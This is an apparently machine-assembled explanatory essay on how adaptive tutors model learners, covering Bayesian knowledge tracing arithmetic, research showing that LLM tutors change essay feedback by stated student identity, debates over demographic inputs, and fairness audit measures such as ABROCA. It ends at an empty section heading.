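# Personalisation versus stereotyping in adaptive AI tutors

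## How adaptive tutors model a learner, and where stereotyping can enter

An adaptive tutor is a computer program that adjusts its teaching to each student. The older kind, the intelligent tutoring system, dates from the late 1960s. It contains explicit models of the subject and the student, and uses rules to choose tasks and hints. The newer kind, the LLM tutor, uses a large language model to write its replies. The model has learned from vast amounts of human text to continue any text it receives.

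An adaptive tutor needs some model of the student before it can adapt. The model may be based on demonstrated skill, meaning what the student's answers, steps and explanations show they can do. It may also be based on the group the student seems to belong to.

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested feedback on 600 real essays, changing only the description of the writer. When the tutor's instructions described the student as Hispanic, the feedback tended to focus more on spelling and formal English. When they described the student as White, it tended to include more suggestions to add evidence and answer counterarguments.

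It can be reasonable for a tutor to give students different help for the same work. Suppose two students make the same mistake in an equation, but one of them has just solved two similar equations correctly. A sensible tutor would treat that student's mistake as a possible lapse and the other student's as a possible gap in knowledge. So it matters what information a tutor acts on, and that depends on how the program represents a student.

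### What a tutor can change

VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes tutoring programs as two nested loops. The outer loop runs once per task, choosing the next problem and, in many systems, deciding when the student has practised enough to move on. The inner loop runs once per step within a task and provides feedback and hints. Inner loop designs vary considerably. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor offers an unrequested hint after two wrong steps in a row, while a tutor for database queries does not respond until the student presses a submit button.

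In these older systems, people wrote the hints in advance, so two students who reached the same hint would mostly read the same words. An LLM tutor writes new sentences each time, so it can vary its wording, its tone, how much it praises and which faults it mentions from student to student, as well as the task and its difficulty.

The learner model (VanLehn uses the older term "student model") is the stored information that guides these choices. Its core is usually an estimate of how well the student has mastered each skill, or "knowledge component", which is one teachable unit such as dividing both sides of an equation. VanLehn notes that it can also include standardised test scores, grade point average, college major and supposed learning styles, and remarks that "student model" is a strange name for such a mixed collection. Even the classic design therefore stores information about what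 kind of student someone is along with estimates of what they can do.

### Estimating mastery from answers

The Cognitive Tutors from Carnegie Mellon University, which about 150 American schools used in 1999–2000, are a pure example of the skill-based approach. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) explains that these tutors represent each skill as a rule. One rule, roughly, is to divide both sides by a when the goal is to solve for X and the equation has the form aX = b. The program compares each step a student takes with the steps its rules would produce to work out which rule the student has applied or failed to apply.

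Knowledge tracing then turns the sequence of right and wrong answers into an estimate of mastery. Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, introduced the standard method, now known as Bayesian knowledge tracing. It assumes that a student either has a skill or lacks it. Nobody can observe which, so the tutor keeps a probability, the mastery estimate, and revises it after every answer. Each skill has four parameters:

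- Initial knowledge, $m_0$: the probability that the student has the skill before any practice.
- Learning, $\ell$: the probability that a student who lacks the skill acquires it at one practice opportunity.
- Slip, $s$: the probability of a wrong answer from a student who has the skill.
- Guess, $g$: the probability of a right answer from a student who lacks it.

Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021), in *pyBKT*, give the update in its cleanest form. Write $m$ for the mastery estimate just before an answer, so that $m$ starts out at $m_0$. After a right answer, Bayes' theorem gives

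$$m_{\text{right}} = \frac{m(1-s)}{m(1-s) + (1-m)g}$$

and after a wrong one

$$m_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{ms}{ms + (1-m)(1-g)}.$$

The numerator is the chance that the student has the skill and gives this answer. The denominator adds the chance that a student without the skill gives the same answer. A last step allows for learning from the attempt itself:

$$m_{\text{next}} = m' + (1-m')\,\ell,$$

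where $m'$ is $m_{\text{right}}$ or $m_{\text{wrong}}$, whichever applies.

Badrinath and colleagues list common values for algebra skills: 0.08 for initial knowledge, 0.3 for learning, 0.05 for slip and 0.15 for guess. With these values, one right answer raises the estimate from 0.08 to 0.36, and the learning step raises it to 0.55. A second right answer raises it to 0.92 and a third to 0.99. The tutors that Corbett and colleagues describe end practice on a set of skills once every estimate reaches 0.95, so this student could stop after three right answers.

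Of the two students who made the same mistake in an equation, the one who erred after two right answers ends up at 0.58, and the one who erred on the first try ends up at 0.30. The second figure is still a rise from 0.08, because the method assumes the same chance of learning from every attempt, right or wrong. This difference, which anyone can check by redoing the arithmetic, is a good reason for the tutor to help the students differently.

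The formulas do not include a student's name, race or school. They do depend on data about other students, because developers estimate the four parameters in advance from the records of what Corbett and colleagues call a "representative group" of students. Every new student starts with that group's figures. The Cognitive Tutors later adjusted the figures for each student, using that student's errors on a fixed set of required problems. The standard method also assumes that students never forget a skill. Newer software such as *StanBKT* (2026) drops this assumption by adding a forgetting parameter.

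Deep knowledge tracing, which Piech and colleagues proposed in 2015, replaces the four parameters with a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one input to the next. *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021) explains that each input encodes which skill a question exercised and whether the student answered correctly. The output gives, for each skill, the probability that the student would answer a question on it correctly. Unlike the basic Bayesian method, the network can learn that progress in one skill predicts progress in another. It also often predicts answers better, though how much better is less clear. Badrinath and colleagues point to a study in which allowing for forgetting was enough to bring the Bayesian method level with the network on several datasets. The network is also harder to interpret, because its internal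 state is a long string of numbers, none of which means "this student probably has the skill" or "this student tends to slip".

### What an LLM tutor has instead

Most LLM tutors keep no separate learner model. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) coded 88 studies of LLM tutoring. Only 20 of the systems explicitly estimated the learner's state, and 14 of those used the estimate to choose what the tutor did next. The count covers published research, so the proportion among commercial products could well differ.

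Without such an estimate, an LLM tutor adapts only to the text it receives. This includes the developer's instructions, the exercise and the conversation so far, and may include a profile drawn from school records, the student's name, or notes from earlier chats. A first name at the top of the page changes the probabilities of the words that come next, just as a wrong sign in the third line of working does, and no formula limits how much either counts. A name cannot alter the outcome in Bayesian knowledge tracing because the equations have no term for it, but keeping a name from affecting an LLM tutor's responses takes deliberate work.

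A student who writes out why they divided by 2 gives far more evidence of what they understand than a tick or a cross does, and a language model can respond to the explanation. But the evidence is scattered through ordinary prose, and the model's reply may not depend on it.

An LLM tutor built into a school platform could receive details about a student without any teacher choosing to send them. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, acknowledges in its account of the essay experiment that a teacher probably would not type in a student's race or language status, but adds that many school platforms already store details such as prior achievement and language status. Tan and colleagues also note that companies hold databases linking test scores, attendance and disciplinary records to gender, race and socioeconomic status.

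### "Stereotype" as a technical term

Programmers deliberately built stereotypes into software long before today's language models. In *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, Rich (1979) wanted programs to adapt to a person without a long questionnaire. Rich observed that people do this by assuming clusters of traits. On hearing that someone is a judge, they suppose the person is well educated and over forty until something shows otherwise. In a program, a stereotype was a set of default assumptions about a group of users, with a trigger that activated it and a confidence rating for each assumption. Evidence about the individual would then overwrite the defaults.

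Rich's demonstration program, Grundy, recommended novels. When a user typed the name John, Grundy activated a stereotype called MAN, which predicted a taste for suspense, a tolerance for violence and little interest in romance. This is an early example of software acting on an identity cue, a detail such as a name, dialect or school that may suggest which group a person belongs to. John also described himself as Jewish, among other things, and Grundy inferred from this that he was politically liberal and interested in religion. When he declined a novel about a young woman who nearly becomes a nun, Grundy went through its reasons for the recommendation one by one, found that religion did not interest him, and corrected that entry.

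In a trial with 23 people, users liked the look of 102 of the 141 books that Grundy chose with its user models, against 54 of the 114 it picked at random. This suggests the defaults carried some information, but they were partly wrong for the people who used the program. The MAN stereotype had to shift away from fast plots and suspense because the men using the program were mostly intellectuals who liked slower books.

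Rich also warns that early inferences have more influence than later ones, because they steer the questions and observations that follow. A tutor that starts by assuming low ability and sets easy exercises may never collect the answers that would refute that assumption. This matters more for teaching than it did for novels. John could reject a book because he knew what he liked, but a student who receives only spelling corrections can't know which comments on the argument are missing.

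One remedy, which Kay argues for in *Learner Control*, is a "scrutable" learner model, in which students can see the stored conclusions and how the program reached them, and can correct what is wrong. The Cognitive Tutors did a little of this with an on-screen Skill Meter, which showed the current mastery estimate for each rule as a bar. Kay expects that programmers would also take more care if they knew learners would read the model, but concedes that a student may not be able to judge an entry labelled "minuend". Older programs stored a stereotype as an entry that one could print out, with its rating and source, but an association inside a language model has no such entry to inspect or overwrite.

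### Where stereotyping can enter

Stereotyping can enter most directly through a stated identity, a group label that somebody gives the tutor in words. In a statistical model the label would be a column of data, and in an LLM tutor it is a sentence in the prompt. Deleting it is easy and often a good idea, but may not achieve much. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, hold that including such attributes as inputs to a predictive model does not typically change its discriminatory effects. Language models may differ, given how strongly the label alone changed the essay comments.

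Deleting group labels achieves little when other variables carry the same information. These variables are called demographic proxies because they can be used to help predict group membership. Kizilcec and Lee give two examples from college admissions: scores on the standard entrance tests, which correlate highly with family background, and grades in advanced courses, which many schools in poorer districts do not offer. But a test score is also evidence of skill, so a designer who removes everything that correlates with a group will lose much of the information a tutor needs.

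Unequal data can harm students even when the model uses no group label or proxy. Suppose the students whose records supplied the four parameters learned faster than the students who now use the tutor. The learning parameter will then be too high for the new students, so the tutor will overestimate their mastery and end practice too soon. Kizilcec and Lee mention a detector of students' emotional states whose developers drew mostly on data from urban students, although rural schools would eventually use it too. Although the distinction may not matter to the students affected, this is misfit rather than stereotyping, because the program applies one rule to everybody.

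Language models can also stereotype learners through associations they pick up from human writing. Tan and colleagues review studies which found that teachers, White teachers in particular, tend to give minority students more praise and less substantive criticism. They see the same pattern in the essay comments and attribute it to the models' training text. That is plausible, but their experiment compares outputs and does not trace any comment back to its origin. Whatever its origin, the pattern can arise without a designer building it in.

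### What counts as stereotyping

Stereotyping here means treating a student differently because of their stated or guessed group membership when their own work does not justify it. Excessive praise for a weak paragraph counts as much as excessive correction, whether or not anyone intended the difference. A student's work includes their record as well as today's answer, which is why the example of the two algebra students above is not stereotyping. Applying a generalisation that is accurate on average can still be stereotyping if the student's answers contradict it.

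The definition is harder to apply to English language learners, because the label describes a skill as well as a group. A student still learning English may want the help with verb tenses that the label tends to bring, and may need a word in the exercise explained before starting the algebra. But the essays in the experiment were identical, and the model could detect any trouble with verb tenses from the text itself. Adding the label led the model to comment more on grammar and less on evidence and counterarguments.

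Disability is harder still, because a student's work may hide what the student needs. Someone with dyslexia may write only three lines because writing is exhausting, and a tutor that judges only those lines will underrate the thinking behind them. Ignoring a disability label could be unfair in this case. But the label in Tan and colleagues' experiment was only "a learning disability designation", which did not specify the disability or what support the student used, and the models responded with simpler vocabulary and advice to write shorter sentences.

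## What probability theory says about using group information

A tutor has to start from some estimate of what a new student knows. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, it starts from the average of earlier students, and a designer could use a more specific average, such as one for each school. Many people would object to using race or family income this way, but they can't object that group averages are never informative. When a tutor knows almost nothing about a student, the average of the student's group will usually predict better than the average of everybody, if the groups differ and the designer has the averages right.

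### The case for a group average

Test scores are partly luck. A student may have slept badly, or the test may happen to cover the one topic the student revised. Kelley's formula, from a 1947 statistics textbook, allows for luck by moving each score some way towards the group's mean:

$$\text{estimate} = r \times \text{score} + (1-r) \times \text{group mean}$$

Here $r$ is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between students. If $r$ is 0, every student's estimate is the group mean, and if $r$ is 1, each student's estimate is their own score (Brennan, 2012, *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*).

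Suppose two students each score 60 on a test with a reliability of 0.8. If one belongs to a group with a mean of 70 and the other to a group with a mean of 50, the estimates of their true scores are 62 and 58. On a short quiz with a reliability of 0.5, the estimates would be 65 and 55, because the group mean gets more weight when the test is less reliable.

The correction reduces error on average. The error variances that Brennan gives imply that Kelley's formula multiplies the average squared error by $r$, so it halves that error on the quiz but removes only a tenth of it on a test with a reliability of 0.9.

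Most of this gain needs no group label, though, because a tutor can also pull every score towards the mean of all students. Suppose that groups account for a tenth of the real variation in what students know (an invented figure), and set the average squared error of the raw quiz scores at 100. Pulling every score towards the overall mean reduces the error to 50, and pulling each score towards the mean of the student's own group reduces it to about 47. The label helps more when the tutor has no score, because guessing the group mean for each student then gives a tenth less error than guessing the overall mean.

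Economists use the same arithmetic to explain statistical discrimination. *Degrees of Devaluation* (2026) models the market for graduates in India. Employers in the model pay graduates according to their expected ability, which is a weighted average of the group's mean and a signal about the individual. The weight on the group mean is the variance of the noise in the signal, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of ability within the group. This weight is the same as Kelley's $1-r$. Because the signal is noisy, employers rely on the group mean even if they don't dislike anybody.

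If a tutor assesses one group less accurately than another, it can treat their students differently even when both groups have the same average ability. For example, a tutor that transcribes spoken answers might make more mistakes with one accent, and giving those transcripts less weight would be statistically sensible. A strong student with that accent would then get a lower estimate than another student with an equally good transcript, and a weak student with the accent would get a higher estimate than another student with an equally poor one. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of economic theory, describes this pattern in wages and notes that the two groups earn the same on average. Comparing group averages would therefore not reveal it.

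An individual student may care little about average error. If a student with a true score of 80 sat many equivalent tests with a reliability of 0.8, the raw scores would average 80, but Kelley estimates based on a group mean of 50 would average 74. Brennan lists this bias as a drawback of the method. Another drawback is that everybody belongs to many groups, and each can give a different Kelley estimate. A girl at a rural school who speaks Polish at home could have one estimate as a girl, another as a rural student and a third as a Polish speaker, and the formula gives no way to choose between them.

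### How quickly answers outweigh the starting estimate

The case for group information is strongest before a student has done anything. Take a tutor that uses Bayesian knowledge tracing with a slip probability of 0.1, a guess probability of 0.2 and a learning probability of 0.1, and that ends practice when the mastery estimate reaches 0.95. One student starts at 0.6, because 60% of students in that student's group already have the skill. Another starts at 0.3 for the same sort of reason. Both then answer every question correctly, and the update formula gives these estimates:

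| Right answers so far | Student who starts at 0.6 | Student who starts at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.97 (practice ends) | 0.92 |
| 3 | | 0.98 (practice ends) |

So the tutor treats students with identical answers differently, but only by one question. An estimate of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1 that the student has the skill, which is 3.5 times the odds of about 0.43 to 1 for an estimate of 0.3. Each right answer multiplies the odds by $(1-s)/g$, here 0.9/0.2 or 4.5, even before the tutor allows for learning, so one right answer more than makes up the difference between the groups.

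A wrong answer changes the odds even more, dividing them by 8. If both students get the first question wrong, each then needs three right answers in a row, so the difference in treatment disappears.

If the two starting estimates come from group membership, the extra question is still stereotyping in the sense defined earlier, because nothing in the second student's work gave a reason for it. It is a mild case, and the extra question has some value as a check. A student who lacks the skill and learns nothing while answering has a 4% chance of guessing two answers in a row correctly and a 0.8% chance of guessing three. The student with the higher starting estimate is therefore more likely to move on too early.

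However, the gap returns with every new skill, because the standard method treats skills separately. A student who has answered everything correctly for a month still starts the next skill at 0.3. Over a course of 200 skills, that could mean 200 extra questions.

The effect of group information also depends on which parameter it changes. Suppose a designer sets the guess probability at 0.4 for one group, believing that its students' right answers are more often lucky. Each right answer then multiplies the odds of mastery by 2.25 instead of 4.5. Answers can outweigh a prejudiced starting estimate fairly quickly, but a prejudiced guess probability affects the estimate for as long as the student uses the tutor, because the standard method updates only the mastery estimate.

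### A level that never changes

None of this supports a tutor that picks a level from a group average and then keeps it. Even if the averages in the example are exactly right, three in ten students from the lower group already have the skill, and the tutor would keep them on beginners' material however well they did later. In Kelley's terms, the tutor treats all of a student's work after the first day as a test with zero reliability.

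A tutor that keeps updating its estimates can still end up nearly as stuck if the level it picks determines which questions it asks, which is Rich's worry about early inferences. Suppose students without the skill get the easy questions right 85% of the time, and students with it get them right 95% of the time. Each right answer then multiplies the odds that a student has the skill by only 1.12. Ignoring learning, a student whose estimate starts at 0.3 would need about 35 right answers in a row to reach 0.95, compared with three on the harder questions.

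An LLM tutor has no update formula, so even this slow correction isn't guaranteed. If its instructions include a line about the student's level or background, that line stays in the prompt for every reply, however many questions the student answers correctly.

### When the model of learning is wrong

The arithmetic so far depends on the four parameters being correct. In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) used simulated students to examine what happens when the parameters are wrong. No student had the skill at the start. Slow learners had a 0.05 chance of acquiring it at each attempt and fast learners had a 0.3 chance, but the two groups were otherwise identical. The researchers fitted one Bayesian model to a mixture of both groups, which gave a learning parameter of about 0.1, and used it to decide when 5,000 students of each kind could stop.

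The Bayesian model ended practice for 5.5% of slow learners before they had the skill, but for only 0.3% of fast ones. This was much better than giving every student the same number of questions, which would take about 46 unneeded questions per student to get the gap that small. A rule used in the ASSISTments homework system, which ends practice after three right answers in a row, left 10.3% of slow learners and 0.9% of fast ones without the skill. Requiring five in a row nearly closed the gap but added about ten unneeded questions per student.

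Neither method used group labels, so the problem is a poorly fitting model rather than stereotyping. When Doroudi and Brunskill gave each kind of learner a model with the right learning parameter, the figures became 3.0% and 2.0%. This result supports knowing more about the learner, specifically how fast each student learns. Doroudi and Brunskill suggest that slow learners could represent students from poorer backgrounds, but this is an assumption. A designer who used family income to sort students into slow and fast would misclassify every poor student who learns quickly.

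In a second set of simulations, students improved a little with each attempt, whereas Bayesian knowledge tracing assumes that students learn a skill all at once. When the tutor declared mastery, slow learners had a 0.49 chance of getting the next question right and fast learners a 0.60 chance. Fitting a separate model to each group left the gap at 0.11, with chances of 0.45 and 0.56. Personalising the parameters did not help because the model's equations were wrong for gradual learning. A tutor based on the gradual model that had generated the data raised the chance to about 0.96 for both groups. When students learned all at once, almost all of them also learned the skill with the gradual method, but slow learners got about 19 unneeded questions each.

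Doroudi and Brunskill call an outcome equitable if different kinds of student reach the same level, however long it takes. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, also consider time, and call a tutor equitable if it teaches every student all the skills in the fewest exercises possible for that student. They concede that no real tutor can meet this standard, because that would require knowing, from the first exercise, how each student learns. The standard can still be used to compare tutors. If two tutors teach the same skills and one never takes longer with any student, that one is more equitable.

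To come closer to the ideal, they recommend starting from any available "side information" about the student and then adapting as answers come in. Taken literally, this advice covers a postcode as well as a pretest. They did not test it, for want of public data containing such information, and built a model for the adapting part instead. It holds several candidate sets of parameters, written $\theta$, such as one for slow and one for fast learners, and weights each by how well it fits the student's answers:

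$$P(\text{mastery}) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{mastery} \mid \theta, \text{answers})\; P(\theta \mid \text{answers})$$

The weights carry over from one skill to the next, so the student who has answered everything correctly for a month no longer starts from scratch. With only one skill to teach, the individualised model did about as well as a single averaged model. With 20 skills, fast learners finished in 120 exercises instead of 170 and still learned 97% of the skills. Slow learners got 493 exercises instead of 467 and learned 97% of the skills instead of 95%. The model also worked fairly well for an intermediate kind of learner that was not among its candidates, who learned 94% of the skills. These are again simulated students who follow the equations of Bayesian knowledge tracing exactly. But the model estimated how fast each student learned from their answers, without any information about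 their group, where a designer might otherwise have tried to guess it from a label.

Tschiatschek and colleagues also warn against the popular practice of checking fairness by comparing AUC (area under the curve) between groups. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. They constructed a model with almost the same AUC for two groups, 0.672 and 0.673. When they used it to decide when to end practice, one group learned 29% of the skills and the other learned 75%. When they gave each group its own correct model, the AUCs were further apart, at 0.739 and 0.671, but both groups learned 96%.

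The example shows that equal accuracy in predicting answers does not guarantee equal teaching. The model looked fair because its AUCs matched across the two groups, but it stopped both after a little over 60 exercises, when one needed about 105 and the other about 308. Its parameters were bizarre, including a 0.4 chance that a student who has the skill answers wrongly, so the example does not indicate how often this happens in practice.

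### The dispute over demographic inputs

Researchers have argued most about using demographic data in models that predict which students will drop out. These models work from a few records per term, which provide far less information than a tutor gets from seeing every step a student takes. If group labels improve predictions anywhere, one would expect them to do so in these models.

Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, tested whether group information improves dropout prediction, using records from a large American public university that covered 93,457 students on campus and 24,198 online. They trained models on earlier intakes to predict which students from the 2018 intake would not return the following autumn. One version included gender, minority status, financial need and whether the student was the first in the family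 to attend college, alongside school grades, test scores, first-term results and other data. The other version left out only those first four attributes. Accuracy on campus was 83.9% either way. Online it was 75.8% with the four attributes and 75.6% without them, not a significant difference. Differences in accuracy between groups did not change significantly either.

The four labels in Yu and colleagues' study together predicted hardly anything about who would drop out. This is a simpler explanation for such results than the common one, that the other data already contain the information in the labels. Yu and colleagues checked the common explanation and found that it could plausibly be true only of gender. *Should Learning Analytics Models Include Sensitive Attributes?*, a study of dropout at an Australian university, likewise found that including such labels had marginal effects, and concluded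 that the effects depend on how strongly a label correlates with the outcome. *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts*, which used a national dataset of high school students, found effects that varied with the model and with the risk score at which it flagged a student.

Yu and colleagues nevertheless favour including the labels. When they added them, students from groups with higher dropout rates moved slightly down the risk ranking, not up as one might fear. They also argue that deliberately leaving out race can amount to a "colorblind" refusal to see structural inequality. A sound statistical idea in the same literature is that a label can help a model interpret other evidence. A test score of 60 from a school without a qualified maths teacher may indicate more ability than a 60 from a school with a good one. But the shift in the rankings was too small to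 change the final predictions by group, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

*Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2023) argued the other side. It describes the evidence on accuracy as mixed, and suggests that the disagreement is partly due to how much other student data each model used. One study in which race improved predictions of college grades had far fewer other variables than studies in which demographic data did not help, which is the pattern Kelley's formula would predict.

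The main objection to using a group label is that a teacher can't act on it. A school can address absences but can't change a student's race, and a model that includes race may give less weight to absences because the two are correlated. A prediction based on race also stays the same when the school improves a student's situation. Broad categories also pull predictions for unusual members towards the group mean. In Seattle, for instance, nearly 40% of the students recorded as Black speak a language other than English at home. The error can also hide a student's need for help, as when a model rates a wealthy white boy who is failing his classes as low-risk and nobody offers him support.

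Baker and colleagues also describe a study in which race helped to predict course grades among students with identical assignment marks and participation. Its researchers saw this as a gain in accuracy. To Baker and colleagues, it looked as though the instructors had marked some students down and the model had learned to predict that bias. I don't think the statistical case for group averages answers this concern, because that case concerns only how accurately we can predict what is in the records, biased or not.

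Baker and colleagues would still collect demographic data, but use it to check whether a model works equally well for every group. They allow exceptions where the stakes are low or the student makes the final choice.

The standard objection to their position is that leaving a label out does not remove its proxies. American law recognises this problem. Kizilcec and Lee explain that a college that never looks at race can still produce a "disparate impact" if its procedure admits disproportionately few applicants from one racial group. Yu and colleagues found that the proxies are sometimes weak, but they used a simple statistical method on tables of grades and course records, and a student's own prose may reveal much more about the student's group.

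Baker and colleagues reply by distinguishing proxies from what they call mediating variables. A proxy predicts the outcome only because it tracks the group, as a postcode may. A mediating variable may also differ between groups, but it predicts the outcome in its own right. An example for a tutor is a low score on a fractions pretest. Poverty may have contributed to the score, but a rich student with the same score also needs help with fractions. The distinction can be hard to draw in practice, but it gives designers a better rule than deleting every variable that correlates with a group.

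### What the theory cannot show

Probability theory gives a way to combine a starting estimate with evidence, but neither the theory nor data about students' answers alone can show how bad each kind of error is. Kelley's formula treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally harmful. A tutor's designer may disagree, since an overestimate can leave a student without a skill, while an underestimate wastes a few minutes. On a simple calculation, a threshold of 0.95 for moving a student on makes sense if moving on without the skill is 19 times as bad as setting one unneeded question.

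Probability theory also cannot settle whether two students with identical answers and different backgrounds are alike. Kizilcec and Lee discuss a definition of fairness that requires similar individuals to receive similar treatment, and note that its application depends on which characteristics count towards similarity. A defender of group averages would include background because it changes the odds. Someone who thinks students should be judged on their own work would leave it out and accept slightly worse predictions at the start.

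The formulas also assume that a student learns at the same rate regardless of the tutor's estimate. If a low starting estimate leads to easier work and less detailed feedback, the student may learn less, and the records will then seem to confirm the estimate. Researchers need a trial that varies what the tutor does to detect this effect. They also need to examine a tutor's actual decisions to find out whether it weighs answers as the formulas recommend.

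## Audits of learner models on student records

Auditors rarely need new data to check whether a learner model works equally well for all students. Tutors already log which questions each student answered and whether the answers were right, and a school district can often add labels such as gender, race or eligibility for free meals. The auditor fits a learner model to most students' records, uses it to predict the remaining students' answers, and compares how accurate the predictions are for each group.

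The learner model usually does not receive students' group labels, which the auditor applies only when sorting the results. A gap in accuracy between groups is therefore not evidence of stereotyping on its own. It may only mean that one set of parameters fits some students badly, as it did the slow learners in Doroudi and Brunskill's simulations.

### ABROCA, a measure of unequal accuracy

The usual measure of accuracy is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a right answer above a wrong one. AUC is also the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. For any cutoff, such as 0.7, some share of the right answers and some share of the wrong ones will have a predicted probability above it. The curve plots the first share against the second for every possible cutoff.

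ABROCA is the area between two groups' curves:

$$\text{ABROCA} = \int_0^1 \left| \text{ROC}_A(x) - \text{ROC}_B(x) \right| dx$$

Here $x$ is the share of wrong answers that clear the cutoff, and $\text{ROC}_A(x)$ is the share of group A's right answers that clear the same cutoff.

Two groups can have the same AUC but different ROC curves. For example, a model might make only two predictions, high and low. In group A, 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones get the high prediction. In group B, the figures are 80% and 40%. Group A's curve runs in straight lines from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.6) to (1, 1), and group B's runs through (0.4, 0.8) instead. The area under each is 0.70. But A's curve is higher on the left and B's is higher on the right, with an area of 0.033 between them on each side, so ABROCA, the total area between the curves, is 0.067. If the curves did not cross, ABROCA would equal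 the difference in AUC.

ABROCA does not detect some errors that matter for tutors, because an ROC curve depends only on the order of the predictions. If a model's predictions for group B were all 0.1 too high, B's curve and ABROCA would stay the same, but a tutor that ends practice when the prediction reaches a fixed threshold would let B's students stop too early.

### Why small samples look biased

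ABROCA also tends to be above zero even when a model is equally accurate for both groups. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated pairs of groups for which a model had an AUC of 0.8. Across 1,000 simulations, the median ABROCA was 0.08 when they tested the model on 100 answers, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000.

The absolute value in the formula inflates the result. Two curves drawn from limited data never coincide, and every chance difference between them adds to the total, whichever group it favours. With 100 answers, 95% of the simulated values fell in a range whose lower end was 0.03, so an auditor could feel 95% sure of a bias that did not exist. The inflation was worse when one group made up 90% of the students or when 90% of the answers had the same outcome, both of which are common in education.

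An auditor can judge an ABROCA value by comparing it with the values that chance would produce in the same data. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) uses a permutation test for this, because ABROCA followed none of the standard distributions that Borchers tried. The auditor shuffles the group labels at random, recalculates ABROCA, and repeats this many times. If the model is equally accurate for both groups, the real ABROCA should be typical of the shuffled values. If the real ABROCA is 0.06 and 30 of 200 shuffles give a value at least that large, the p-value is about 0.15, which is weak evidence of a gap. Shuffling labels between students is safer than shuffling them between single answers, because answers from the same student tend to be similar.

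A permutation test protects against false alarms, but it can't make up for a small sample. With 1,000 test answers split evenly between two groups, Borchers found an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. Even with 2,000 answers, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 was well below 80%. Many published findings of "no bias" come from samples of about this size, so they are weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

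### Bayesian knowledge tracing: equal overall, unequal by skill

In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors*, Zambrano, Zhang and Baker (2024) used a school year of records from 5,856 students in one American district, a large enough sample for at least the larger groups. The students had each solved about 1,400 problem steps in MATHia, a maths tutor made by Carnegie Learning. The researchers fitted a Bayesian model for each skill and found an overall AUC of 0.782. The AUC was 0.783 for Black students, 0.785 for Hispanic students and 0.780 for White students. It was slightly higher for English learners (0.790) than for other students (0.780).

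The widest gap between racial groups was 0.017, and one of the two groups had only 14 students. Combinations such as Hispanic girls or White English learners differed by at most 0.033, and the groups at the extremes were again very small. This is good evidence that the standard method can predict about equally well for large groups. But the result may not hold for other tutors. Zambrano and colleagues point out that all the students came from one district, and that MATHia's developers have spent more than two decades rewriting questions that the Bayesian model predicted badly.

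They also tested what happens when a group is missing from the training data. They trained a detector of careless mistakes without one group at a time, then tried it on the group they had left out. Its correlation with the target was 0.84 for all students together and never fell below 0.82 for a whole group it had not seen. This is only partly reassuring for schools whose students differ from those in the developers' records, because the target came from the Bayesian model's estimate of which mistakes were slips. If that estimate were wrong for some group, the detector would reproduce the error.

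Equal accuracy across all skills combined can hide large differences on individual skills. Stinar, Lee and colleagues, in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, also used MATHia, with 8,549 students over two school years. They compared "emerging readers" with the other students. Another model predicted students' performance on a state English test from how they handled MATHia's introductory lesson, and those with the lowest quarter of predictions counted as emerging readers.

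In 2021–22, emerging readers got 68.7% of steps right at the first attempt and other students got 77.6%. The Bayesian model predicted 70.8% and 75.2%. It therefore overrated emerging readers by about two points and underrated the others by about as much, which made the predicted gap about half the real one. Stinar and colleagues treat the lower predictions for emerging readers as a small bias against them, but if a tutor acted on those predictions, it would be more likely to harm these students by giving them too little practice. The typical size of the errors did not differ significantly between the groups, and ABROCA is also poorly suited to detecting this kind of error.

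Results for single skills were much less even. For "apply exponent", the model's predicted success rate was 26 points lower for emerging readers. Some of that gap must reflect real differences in performance, since the model had no information about reading and used only the students' answers. But among answers with the same outcome, the model still classed emerging readers' answers as right less often, by an average of 18 points. Predictions were lower for emerging readers on 36 of the 50 skills.

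Of the skill models that Stinar and colleagues report, the one for "geometric transform" had the smallest gap, at 0.9 points. Its AUC was 0.512, barely better than chance. A model that gives every student the same prediction will always look fair when judged by this gap.

They then tried reweighting, a standard remedy that changes how much each answer counts while the model learns. An answer from group $g$ with outcome $y$ gets the weight

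$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)},$$

which removes the statistical link between group and outcome. With the 2021–22 figures, and assuming that both groups answered equally many questions per student, a right answer from an emerging reader would count as about 1.10 answers and a wrong one as about 0.78. Reweighting made practically no difference. The gap on "apply exponent" stayed at 26 points. A plausible reason is that a Bayesian model has only four numbers per skill to adjust, and it applies the same four to everybody whatever the weights.

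Stinar and colleagues suggest a better remedy, treating reading as a separate skill. A word problem on exponents would then test both reading and exponents, and a wrong answer could lower the estimate for reading instead of the one for exponents. The tutor would adapt to what the student has shown, and it would not mark down a student who reads well for being labelled an English learner.

### Speed as a missing variable

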